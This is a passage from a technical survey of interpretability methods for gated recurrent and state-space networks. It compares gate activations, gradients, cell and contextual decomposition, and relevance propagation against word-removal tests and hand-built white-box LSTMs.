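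**Saturation.** A derivative also describes only small changes. Suppose two tokens each contribute 0.9 to the same memory entry, which then holds 1.8. The tanh of 1.8 is 0.947, but its slope at that point is only about 0.10, so gate times derivative gives each token 0.093. These scores add up to less than a fifth of the 0.947 that the two tokens produced together. Removing one token would lower the tanh by 0.231.

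**Distance.** The product of forget gates makes derivatives fade for early tokens, sometimes even when the network depends on them. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to classify sequences of 100 steps of random noise, with a signal added in a known block. When the signal was in the middle, between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate, but the overlap between the saliency of its inputs and the signal was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the signal in the last 30 steps the overlap was still only 0.019. (Their overlap measure also compares magnitudes, so small derivatives lower it wherever they occur.)

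This raises a doubt about the neutral example, because "with her family" ends its sentence, but fading is probably not the main explanation. ESIM's classifier uses the average and maximum of the hidden states, which gives every position a short path to the output. Fading would also have produced a peak at the end of the other two hypotheses, but Ghaeini and colleagues found a markedly different pattern there, and "nap" is in the middle of its sentence.

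### Word scores with and without later forget gates

Murdoch and Szlam split a label's score into one part for each word, without using derivatives. They propose two ways to do this, which differ only in whether they account for what happens to a word's content after the network reads it.

The simpler method, *cell difference*, uses the change in memory at the moment of reading. Token $j$'s part of the score for label $a$ is

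$$w_a \cdot \big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big)$$

where $w_a$ is the label's vector of readout weights. The other method, *cell decomposition*, replaces the memory at each step with the portion of it that survives to the end:

$$w_a \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{k \le j} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k < j} e_k\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $e_k$ is token $k$'s contribution. With either method, the parts add up to the full score. Murdoch and Szlam then exponentiate each part, so a value above 1 supports the label and a value below 1 counts against it.

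Cell difference and cell decomposition give different scores when the network forgets something. Suppose the first token writes 0.6 to an empty memory entry, and the second has a forget gate of 0.1 and writes nothing. If the output gate and readout weight are 1, cell difference gives the first token 0.54 and the second -0.48. Both look important, although only 0.06 remains in memory. Cell decomposition gives them 0.06 and 0. Cell difference ignores the later forget gates, which can produce false positives like those Murdoch and Szlam saw.

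They tested the scores by using them to turn an LSTM into a list of rules. They searched for phrases of one to five words whose scores, averaged over every occurrence, were consistently high for one label relative to the other, and ranked these phrases. The resulting classifier goes down the list and returns the label of the first phrase it finds in the document. For Yelp restaurant reviews, the positive phrases include "definitely come back again" and the negative ones include "not worth the money".

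They tried this on Yelp reviews, on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and on WikiMovies, where the network answers a question about a film by picking a name or other term from Wikipedia text. For comparison, they extracted rules from gradients, scoring each word by the norm of the derivative with respect to its embedding.

| Source of the rules | Yelp accuracy (%) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank accuracy (%) | WikiMovies accuracy (%) |
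|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition, with later forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Cell difference, without them | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| The LSTM itself, without rules | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |

Including the later forget gates adds about five points on Yelp and WikiMovies but nothing on the Stanford sentences. Murdoch and Szlam write that cell decomposition "equals or outperforms" cell difference, but on the Stanford data it is 1.2 points worse, a difference of about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences that could easily be chance. The larger gain on Yelp makes sense, because its reviews average 160 words and give the network far more opportunity to forget. On WikiMovies, the benefit also depends on the question. For a film's genre, the rules score 65% with the later forget gates and 42% without them, while for finding a director's film they score 82% with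 the gates and 84% without.

The large gap between the decompositions and the gradients is harder to interpret. A gradient norm has no sign, which makes it poorly suited to finding phrases that support one label over another.

The test also measures faithfulness only indirectly. It compares the rules with the correct labels rather than with the LSTM's predictions, so a rule that reproduced one of the LSTM's mistakes would count as an error. And because it averages a phrase's score over all its occurrences, it is little help in explaining any single prediction. For example, the rules give "witty dialogue" the same sentiment in every review, but one review complains that a classic's witty dialogue gets a "baffling casual approach". The LSTM classified this review correctly and the rules did not.

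Cell decomposition assumes that a word's candidate belongs to that word alone, even though it also depends on earlier words. It also adds the words in reading order, and because of the tanh, that order affects each word's score. If two tokens each contribute 0.9 to an entry, the first gets 0.716 and the second gets 0.231 only because it came second.

### Contextual decomposition and how gates carry negation

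Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) address both assumptions in *Beyond Word Importance* with a method called contextual decomposition. They start by observing that gates multiply together information from different words. In "not funny", the input gate that scales the candidate for "funny" depends on both words.

Suppose one memory entry records praise. Before the sigmoid, its input gate at "funny" receives 1 from "funny" and -3 from "not", and the bias is zero. The gate would be 0.73 with "funny" alone, but "not" lowers it to 0.12. If the candidate value is 0.8 and depends only on "funny", the network writes 0.095 to this entry instead of 0.585.

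In a heat map, the small gate would suggest that the network relied little on "funny". The gate is actually small because of "not", but the heat map wouldn't show this. Cell decomposition wouldn't show it either, since in this entry it would assign a small positive amount to "funny" and nothing to "not".

Contextual decomposition splits the gate into a share for each source. A word's share is the average of the change it makes over the different orders in which one could add the sources. Adding "funny" before "not" raises the gate by 0.231, and adding it afterwards raises the gate by 0.072, so its share is 0.151. The share of "not" is -0.532. The bias gets the remaining 0.500, which is the value of the gate when it receives nothing. Multiplying each share by the candidate gives

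$$0.095 = \underbrace{0.400}_{\text{bias} \times \text{funny}} + \underbrace{0.121}_{\text{funny} \times \text{funny}} - \underbrace{0.426}_{\text{not} \times \text{funny}}$$

Contextual decomposition gives "funny" the first two terms, a clearly positive 0.521. The third term is an interaction between the two words, and counts only towards phrases that contain both. The whole phrase "not funny" therefore scores 0.095. (In this example "not" merely cancels the praise. To make the review negative, it would also have to change the candidate or write something to another entry.)

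The same averaging removes the dependence on reading order. The two tokens that each contributed 0.9 now get 0.473 each. Averaging also helps where a derivative captures only the effect of small changes. Removing the input from "not" would raise the amount written by 0.49, but multiplying that input by the derivative gives an effect of only 0.25, because a nearly closed gate responds little to small changes.

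Murdoch and colleagues looked for this interaction in a trained sentiment classifier, using phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They took the whole phrase's score and subtracted the scores of the negation word and of the part it negates. The remainder differed clearly between negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative. This is evidence that the LSTM had learned to process negation and was not just adding up the sentiment of separate words.

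They also examined the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other methods they tried, including cell decomposition, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. To test this more widely, they collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, a gradient method 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and cell decomposition 0.

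Cell decomposition may still describe the network correctly despite that zero. If "used to be" led the LSTM to compute a negative candidate at "favorite", then a negative score for "favorite" accurately describes what the LSTM wrote there. Contextual decomposition instead estimates what the phrase would contribute without the influence of its context. The test also uses human labels for the phrases as its standard, so it is closer to a test of plausibility. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that such labels ignore the rest of the sentence, which the LSTM can use.

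**Which interactions belong to a phrase.** A phrase's score in contextual decomposition depends on how the method assigns interactions between the phrase and other words. The original version excludes every product of the phrase's content and a gate share from other words. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, point out that this can discard relevant information. In "the boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. They therefore count a product towards the phrase when the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies the gate, but not when the context supplies the content and the phrase supplies the gate. By this rule, the score of "funny" in the example would drop from 0.521 to 0.095.

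Both scores correctly sum terms from the same network. The first describes "funny" on its own, while the second describes what the network wrote at "funny" after "not" had partly closed the gate, so a reader needs to know which score a heat map shows.

Jumelet and colleagues also criticise how Murdoch and colleagues treat the bias. Murdoch and colleagues always add it first when they average over orders, because this improved their results, but it gives the bias a relatively large share. Jumelet and colleagues use every order instead. With this version, they found that a language model's choice of a plural verb depended strongly on the subject, while its choice of a singular verb did not. Singular seems to be a default built into the model's weights. This fits the gates of individual units described earlier, some of which open for plural subjects and stay low for singular ones.

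Contextual decomposition assumes that averaging over orders is a fair way to divide a nonlinear function, and that its user has assigned the interactions sensibly. It does not divide the output gate, because doing so did not improve Murdoch and colleagues' results. Arras, Osman and colleagues suspect that the shares become inaccurate when gates are close to 0 or 1, which might explain why the method failed on a tiny network trained to subtract.

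### Layer-wise relevance propagation and gates as fixed multipliers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one label, called *relevance*, and passes it back through the network until every word has a share. Where the network computes a weighted sum, each term gets a share of the sum's relevance in proportion to the term's value. For example, if terms of 3 and -1 add up to 2, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the terms get relevances of 3 and -1.

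There is no obvious way to divide relevance between a gate and the content it multiplies. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. The gate still affects the result, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product gets little relevance. In effect, the method treats the gate as a connection weight that varies from word to word.

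In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues work out what this rule does to the memory of a simplified LSTM, whose candidates depend only on the current word. Each token's relevance is the amount it wrote to memory, times all the later forget gates, times a constant shared by all tokens, so it is proportional to the token's contribution. Gate times derivative, cell decomposition and relevance propagation are therefore all based on the same product, but they differ in how they treat the tanh and the influence of earlier words.

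In a standard LSTM, the relevance that reaches a candidate flows back to the current word and the previous hidden state. If "not" has changed the candidate for "good", then "not" can receive part of that relevance. Cell decomposition would give all of it to "good".

Relevance scores are unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. In the three-token example, the contributions add up to only 0.048. If the memory entry has a relevance of 1, the tokens get about 6.4, 0.8 and -6.2, and a slight change in any contribution would change these scores a lot. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to limit this, which loses a little relevance.

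The signs of the relevance scores are useful for sentiment. Arras, Osman and colleagues averaged the scores for the predicted negative label over 213 two-word phrases like "not good". Negation words averaged 2.5 and the positive words after them averaged -1.4, so the method correctly separates evidence for the label from evidence against it.

Unlike an input gate in a left-to-right LSTM, relevance can also reflect words that come later in the sentence. In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues found that "n't" counted in favour of the label "very negative" before words like "funny", and against it before words like "waste".

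Arras, Osman and colleagues compared several ways of dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. They took film review sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, removed up to three words from each, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0, and removing the words whose individual deletion most lowers the probability of the correct label scores 100.

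| Method of scoring words | Scaled effect of removing the top words |
|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the content | 97 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 |
| Derivative times embedding | 66 |
| Squared derivative | 35 |
| Relevance, divided in proportion to the two values | 15 |
| Relevance, half to the gate | -3 |

In one sentiment classifier, giving the gate half the relevance makes the scores no better than random. This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons against treating a gate's value as information about the word, but the result might differ for a network that uses its gates in another way.

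Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested these methods without removing any words. In one experiment, they joined ten random sentences from newsgroup posts, had a network predict the topic, and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a post on that topic. In another, they had the network predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and checked whether the highest-scoring word was the verb's subject. The table shows how often each method succeeded. The verb results include only cases where the network predicted correctly.

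| Method | Topic, LSTM (%) | Topic, GRU (%) | Verb, LSTM (%) | Verb, GRU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, gates as multipliers | 79 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| Cell decomposition | 77 | 75 | 86 | 84 |
| Derivative times embedding | 59 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| Norm of the derivative | 25 | 45 | 63 | 48 |
| Random word | 22 | 20 | 27 | 27 |

Always choosing the word just before the verb would succeed 66% of the time, more often than the norm of the derivative does. That should make readers cautious about saliency plots that show only norms, although Poerner and colleagues took derivatives with respect to word embeddings rather than gates.

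Cell decomposition does almost as well as relevance propagation on the LSTM but falls behind on the GRU. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it follows only the additive path through memory and misses information that takes other routes. Their version of relevance propagation doesn't pass relevance through the gates either, so its advantage presumably comes from tracing the candidate values back to earlier words.

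The relevance propagation rule gives a token no credit for opening or closing a gate, even when the gate carries the information. In the "not funny" example, it would give "funny" the full 0.095 and "not" nothing for closing the gate.

Arras and colleagues describe a trained network in which whether the gate receives relevance matters. In a simple game, an agent earns a reward for each coin it collects, but only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network was an LSTM without forget or output gates. It learned to predict the total reward by opening an input gate when the moneybag appeared and counting the coins after that. A rule that assigned all the relevance to the content gave some to the coins but none to the moneybag. A rule that passed some relevance through the gate gave the moneybag a share too, although it was one of the rules that had done so poorly on film reviews.

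## Removing inputs to check what gates indicate

Removal tests such as leave-one-out measure a word's influence by removing it from the input and seeing how the output changes, whereas gradients and decompositions estimate it from values inside the network. Removal tests can check any score of word importance, so they can compare gate size, gradients and a random guess on the same scale.

### Rank correlations and areas under curves

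Removing one input at a time gives a list of changes in the output to set beside the list of scores. The usual comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the two orders:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s two ranks. The coefficient $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, -1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier three-token example, the order by input gate was the reverse of the order by contribution. The rank differences are 2, -2 and 0, so $\rho$ is 1 - 48/24 = -1.

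The alternative is to remove inputs cumulatively, highest score first, and plot accuracy after each removal. Suppose a classifier labels every sentence in a set correctly. If removing each sentence's top-scoring word cuts accuracy to 70%, and removing the next word cuts it to 50%, the average height of the curve is 72.5%. With a worse score, the same two removals might cut accuracy only to 90% and then 80%, for an average height of 90%. This average is the area under the curve, and a smaller area indicates a better score. Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the lowest-scoring inputs first. A larger area is then better, because a good score ranks the inputs that matter most highly, so they are removed last.

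### Broken sentences, redundant words and retraining

Removing words creates inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. Poerner and colleagues objected that a sentence with a word missing may be ungrammatical. The network's output may then change partly because the sentence is odd. Removing words in more than one way is a partial check. Arras and colleagues got similar results whether they deleted words and joined the remaining ones or set the deleted words' embeddings to zero.

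Leave-one-out can also underrate redundant words. In "a dull, tedious film", either adjective might be enough for a negative label, so removing one changes little and both score near zero. Li and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction.

Retraining the network without the input avoids the problem of odd inputs, since the new network has never seen anything else. But it tests whether the task needs the input, rather than whether the original network relied on it. Li and colleagues trained small networks to predict properties of words, such as part of speech, from a standard set of embeddings, and found that zeroing dimension 31 hurt performance far more than zeroing any other. When they removed that dimension and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both, the retrained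 networks performed as well as the originals, so the tasks didn't need dimension 31 even though the original networks relied on it.

A small drop in performance after retraining without an input therefore doesn't show that the original network ignored that input. A large drop is more informative, because if networks do much worse without the input, a network that does well with it must be using it.

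### A feature gate that ranked the most useful feature last

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on gates in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. Their gate acts on a fixed list of input features in a network with no memory, so it is not an LSTM gate. But it multiplies each value by a learned number between 0 and 1, as an LSTM's input gate does, and researchers in several fields interpret such numbers as importance.

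The network estimates properties of brain tissue from the electroencephalogram (EEG) it produces, a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Deshmukh and colleagues simulated the recordings with a standard model of a small column of cortex, so they knew the true values of the four properties to be estimated, such as how strongly the neurons are connected. They computed seven summary features at each of five electrodes and trained the network to estimate the properties from these features.

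A small gating network took the seven features, averaged over the electrodes, and produced seven weights for each recording. The main network then received each standardised feature multiplied by its weight. One variant used a sigmoid to set each weight independently, while the other used a softmax to make the weights sum to one, so raising one weight lowered others. The two networks trained together on the same objective, and nothing separately encouraged the weights to reflect importance.

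To have something to compare the gate scores with, Deshmukh and colleagues left out one feature at a time, retrained from scratch, and measured the drop in $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true properties that the estimates account for. They repeated everything with nine random seeds. The gate scores below are each feature's weight times its absolute value, averaged over recordings and seeds.

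| Feature | Drop in $R^2$ when removed | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

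Removing total signal power hurt performance five times as much as removing any other feature, yet this feature had the lowest gate score with the sigmoid gate and the second lowest with the softmax gate. The rank correlation between a feature's gate score and the performance lost by removing it, averaged over nine seeds, was -0.607 for the sigmoid gate and -0.556 for the softmax gate. It was negative for every seed with both gates.

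Deshmukh and colleagues describe the gates' rankings as consistent across seeds, and the two variants' rankings had a correlation of 0.643 with each other. The networks also performed reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid and 0.761 with the softmax.

The exact correlations are weaker evidence than the result for total signal power. Removing any one of four features worsens performance by 0.031 to 0.042, with standard deviations of about 0.01, so their ranking is not very informative. Five of the softmax scores lie between 0.123 and 0.132. Excluding total signal power weakens both correlations to -0.41.

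Multiplying the gate weights by the feature's size also affects the result. With the gate weights alone, the correlations are -0.298 and -0.214, still negative but about half as strong. Standardised features all have the same standard deviation, but one with occasional extreme values has a smaller average size. Total signal power may therefore score low partly because of how its values are distributed, regardless of the gate weights.

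Because the standard involves retraining, the features with high gate scores are harder to judge. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so a retrained network could probably replace one with the other, and the gated networks may still have relied on both. Such a substitution can't explain the result for total signal power. Judging by the number of training runs, Deshmukh and colleagues seem to have removed features only from the network without a gate, whose $R^2$ fell to about 0.58 when total signal power was removed. But the sigmoid-gated network received the same features and reached 0.792, so it must have been using total signal power despite the low gate score.

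It could have done so in at least two ways. First, the next layer can undo a small gate. If a feature is multiplied by 0.4, following connections that are 2.5 times as strong cancel the reduction. Second, the gate weights depend on all seven features, so the weights on the other six can carry information about signal power. Both are possible in an LSTM. Larger candidate or readout weights can make up for small gates, and in the coin game described earlier, the gate itself carried the information that the agent had picked up the moneybag.

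The EEG result only partly applies to text. Total signal power always arrives in the same place, so a fixed factor can compensate for its gate. An LSTM applies the same weights to every token, so rescaling an entry's gates and candidates, as in the earlier example, keeps the tokens in the same order within that entry and can change their order only in an average over entries. The EEG result is therefore stronger evidence against comparing gate sizes between entries or averaging over them than against comparing two tokens within one entry.

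It does show that a gate can give a low score to an input the network needs, even when the gate is stable and trained for accuracy and the network performs well.

### Gate values in a transformer that skips layers

Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, used gates to rank tokens rather than features. Each layer of a transformer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's hidden state. Their method, GateSkip, scales the update first:

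$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell \odot o_\ell$$

Here $o_\ell$ is the update at layer $\ell$, and $g_\ell$ is a vector of sigmoid values computed from the hidden state $h_\ell$. Training penalises large gates. To save computation, the program averages each token's gate vector, which is the usual measure of gate size, and skips the layer for the tokens with the lowest averages.

When GateSkip's gates chose which tokens to skip in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, saving 15% of the computation, average accuracy on two benchmarks that require written reasoning was 22.1%, compared with 1.7% for random skipping. The gates evidently carry some information about which updates the model can do without. The comparison probably exaggerates how much, because GateSkip's model was trained with skipping and the random baseline seems to have used a Llama model that wasn't. Training the rest of the model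 to adapt also matters. In a further experiment at the same saving, accuracy was 23.2% when the whole model was trained with the gates and 12.7% when only the gates were trained.

Laitenberger and colleagues also propose using the gate values to interpret models. In a sample arithmetic problem, prepositions, pronouns and articles had lower values than content words, much as in Wang and Jiang's averages for LSTMs. Punctuation and the marker that opens every sequence had the highest values. Over three test sets, the opening marker's average was about 0.01 above the next token's.

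In an LSTM that reads left to right, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Nothing comes before the opening marker, so its hidden states and gate values are the same for every prompt. These values may reflect a general role for the marker in the model, but they can't show what any particular answer depended on.

The differences between tokens are also tiny. In one attention layer, tokens to skip had average gate values of about 0.68 to 0.695, and tokens to keep clustered around 0.702. Moving a gate from 0.69 to 0.70 changes the update by about 1.5%. Ranking tokens by gate value can still be useful for choosing which ones to skip, but a heat map scaled to such a narrow range would make small differences look large.

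In a prompt asking for help with building a chemical weapon, GateSkip's gates were highest at "chemical weapon" and "please". Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that such values could reveal which words a safety refusal depends on, and speculate that the model was weighing the politeness of the request. This is one prompt, and they don't report removing "please" to see whether the response changes. Skipping a layer can't replace that test, because the token remains in the input and later tokens can still use it. GateSkip measures how much more processing a token needs, which can differ from how much the answer depends on it.

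### Mamba layers as implicit attention

Mamba is closer to an LSTM, since each layer has a memory that decays and receives new content. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that the core of such a layer is a form of attention. For a single memory entry, it computes

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. Substituting each step into the next, as for the LSTM, gives

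$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( c_t \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k \; b_j \Big) x_j$$

The bracketed term is the implicit attention weight of token $j$ at step $t$. In it, $b_j$ acts as an input gate, the factors $a_k$ act as forget gates, and $c_t$ resembles an output gate. Both $b_j$ and $c_t$ can be negative, so the weights can be too. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the layer's inputs but not on its previous memory. Once the layer has computed them, its core is an exact weighted sum of those inputs, with no tanh and no indirect effects through earlier gates.

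A single learned step size $\Delta_t$ controls both writing and erasing, with $a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $b_t = \Delta_t B_t$, where $A$ is negative. A large step therefore writes more and erases more, as a large update gate does in a GRU. If $A = -1$, $B_t$ and $c_t$ are 1, and the step sizes at three tokens are 1, 1 and 2, then the implicit weights at the third token are 0.05, 0.14 and 2. The first two tokens have unequal weights despite their equal step sizes, and the third token's step has erased most of both.

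Drawing a heat map still requires averaging. A small image version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix of weights, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads per layer.

Zimerman and colleagues extended the formula to most of the rest of the Mamba block. A short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and a nonlinear function rescales the result before it reaches the memory, and a separate gate branch then multiplies the memory's output. They wrote each step as an input-dependent matrix and multiplied the matrices together. The same approach works for other gated recurrent models, including HGRN, whose memory update has the same form as an LSTM's.

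They then tested the two sets of weights on an image classifier by masking between 10% and 90% of each ImageNet picture and measuring accuracy. The table gives areas under the curve, in percent.

| Score | Most relevant first, core only (lower is better) | Most relevant first, more of the block | Least relevant first, core only (higher is better) | Least relevant first, more of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
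| Raw weights | 17.27 | 13.26 | 34.03 | 47.71 |
| Weights multiplied through the layers | 18.81 | 12.83 | 41.86 | 50.04 |
| Weights combined with gradients | 16.62 | 11.35 | 39.63 | 51.31 |

Including more of the block improves every score in both directions. Each comparison uses the same network and pictures, so the odd look of masked pictures can't easily explain the gain. That odd look would be a problem when comparing different networks. Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive than a transformer to blacked-out patches, and suggest blurring them instead.

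The core-only weights already include the later decay factors, so they correspond to an LSTM's accumulated weights rather than to its input gates alone. Even these weights left out much of what determined the prediction. Adding gradients to the fuller weights helped again, which fits the earlier results for LSTMs. None of these tests scores a token by its own gate alone.

The gains are smaller on text. Zimerman and colleagues tested two Mamba language models on school science questions, adding words back in order of relevance. Their version raised the area from 0.915 to 0.934 for one model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the other. When they removed the least relevant words first, the resulting error was 10% and 13% lower.

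More components don't always give a better map, either. Zimerman and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched the outlines of objects in pictures. The full version had an overlap of 62.5%, compared with 53.2% for the core alone and 50.6% for everything except the convolution. (Matching an object's outline is closer to a test of plausibility, since the classifier might rely on the background.)

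The weights in these tests still don't account for the size of the content they multiply. In LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso compute the vector that each token adds to the layer's output and use its norm as the score. They tested this on German-to-English translations in which people had marked the corresponding words. In four Mamba models, using the best layer for each method, the error rate was 0.84 or 0.85 for implicit attention and between 0.44 and 0.52 for the norms.

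This is a large improvement, but it measures agreement with the expected word pairs, and a model could translate a word correctly by relying on the words around it. The norms are also approximate, because the nonlinear function after the convolution doesn't split exactly between neighbouring tokens. Removing that function and training further made the split exact and hardly changed the error rate, so the approximation probably isn't responsible for the result.

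### Word deletion in a sentiment LSTM

The most useful template for testing what gate size indicates in text LSTMs is a word-removal experiment that Arras and colleagues used in 2017 to evaluate layer-wise relevance propagation. They used a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero.

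The test removed words in order of relevance and measured the change in accuracy. In sentences the network had classified correctly, it removed the most relevant words first, which should make accuracy fall steeply if the relevance scores are good. In sentences the network had misclassified, it removed the words with the lowest relevance to the correct class first. Accuracy should then rise steeply, because good scores should be lowest for the words that misled the network, and removing those words should correct the prediction.

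Relevance propagation had the largest effect in both halves. The squared derivative did better than random removal on the correctly classified sentences but worse on the others. It is never negative, so its lowest values go to words that hardly matter, such as "into" and "that", rather than to words that count against the correct class.

Gate size would probably fail in the same way. It has no sign either, and if this network resembles Wang and Jiang's, the smallest gate values would mostly be on stop words. Removing those words first would seldom correct a mistake.

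Arras and colleagues added leave-one-out to the later version of the test. On correctly classified sentences, it did about as well as relevance propagation. On misclassified sentences, leave-one-out based on probabilities did best. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because its scores already come from removing words.

### The missing experiment on LSTM gates

None of these deletion tests ranked words by gate size. A brief search found no study that correlates LSTM gate size with leave-one-out scores on text, though one may exist. The two methods developed separately, and Murdoch and colleagues describe scores for individual words and plots of raw gate activations as separate lines of research in their review of earlier work on LSTMs.

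Li and colleagues found that removing sentiment words affected LSTMs more than a simple recurrent network. The average score for removing "wonderful" was 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in the simple network. They suggest this is because gates help LSTMs focus on such words, but they didn't measure the gates. Both LSTMs have gates, so the threefold difference between them needs another explanation, and for "hated" the simple network scored higher than the one-directional LSTM.

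The scoring formula may account for part of the pattern. It divides the change in the negative log-likelihood by its original value, which is close to zero when the network is confident. If removing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 9.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.51, the score is only 0.3, although the drop is the same. A more confident network can therefore have much higher scores without relying more on the word.

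The missing experiment would take little compute. It could use a single-layer, one-directional LSTM that classifies film reviews from its last hidden state, trained with several random seeds. For every token in every test sentence, a researcher would record the mean and norm of the input gate, the norm of the accumulated weight, and the contribution multiplied by the output gate and readout weights. They would then remove each token, record the change in the predicted label's score, and compute $\rho$ within each sentence. Because gate size has no sign, it is fairest to compare it with the absolute size of the change.

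Removing words in two ways, such as deleting them and substituting plausible ones, would show how much the results depend on the method. If the effects measured by the two methods have a correlation of only 0.7, for example, a correlation of 0.6 between gate size and the effect of removal would be impressive.

A positive correlation over whole sentences wouldn't be enough to show that gates indicate which words matter most. For example, a sentence could have four content words and four stop words, with every content word having a larger gate and a larger effect when removed than any stop word. Within each group, the order by gate size could still be the exact reverse of the order by effect, so that the content word with the largest gate has the smallest effect of the four. The rank correlation over all eight words would be 0.52, entirely because of the difference between the groups.

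The correlation among content words, with frequency and position held constant, is therefore more informative. Position matters because the effect of removing a word may depend on where it is in the sentence. In the sentences Arras and colleagues studied, most of the relevance fell in the second half, except for the neutral class, perhaps because reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end.

Sentence pairs would hold frequency and position fixed. A researcher could also remove "cat" in the comparison suggested earlier, between the gate at "cat" when the premise is about a cat and when it is about a dog. If removing the word changes the prediction much more when the premise is about a dog, a gate that tracks importance should be larger there too.

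## Networks whose important tokens are known in advance

A removal test still compares one estimate of importance with another, because nobody knows for certain which tokens a trained network relies on. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Relevance propagation marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence that a post was about electronics. The network had probably learned to use the name as a clue, since 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection are in electronics posts. But the score looks like a mistake when compared with a person's list of the post's relevant words, which leaves the name out.

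One way to create a known answer for testing explanations is to design data in which only certain inputs determine the label. This isn't always enough, because a network may learn a shortcut that ignores some of those inputs. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A heat map that left out the centre would have been faithful to this network, but it would have looked wrong when compared with the design.

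Setting the network's weights by hand avoids the problem. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) does this for an image classifier, and argues that designing a training set to rule out every shortcut would be harder, if it is possible at all. As Zhang and colleagues point out, such a test can refute the claim that a method is faithful for a whole class of networks, since one failure is enough, but success on one network doesn't show that the method will succeed on others.

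The main work of this kind on LSTMs is Hao's *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020). Hao built four LSTMs that solve simple problems about strings of symbols, and published the weights. The paper tests five methods for scoring tokens but doesn't test gate size, so the conclusions about gates below are deductions from Hao's weights.

### A counter whose gates never close

The simplest network has one memory entry and decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. A large constant bias keeps all three gates at 1, to within rounding error. The candidate is 0.46 for every "a" and -0.46 for every "b", so the memory holds a running count of a's minus b's, in units of 0.46. The network outputs "true" if the tanh of the final memory is above a threshold of about 0.22.

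For the string "aab", the memory ends at 0.46 and the score is 0.43, so the answer is "true".

| | First a | Second a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 0.46 | 0.46 | -0.46 |
| Score without this token | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

The gate activations are the same size for every token, so a heat map of them would be a single colour. This correctly reflects that each token moves the count by the same amount, but it doesn't show that the "b" counts against the answer. Removing either "a" changes the answer to "false", while removing the "b" makes the network more confident that the answer is "true".

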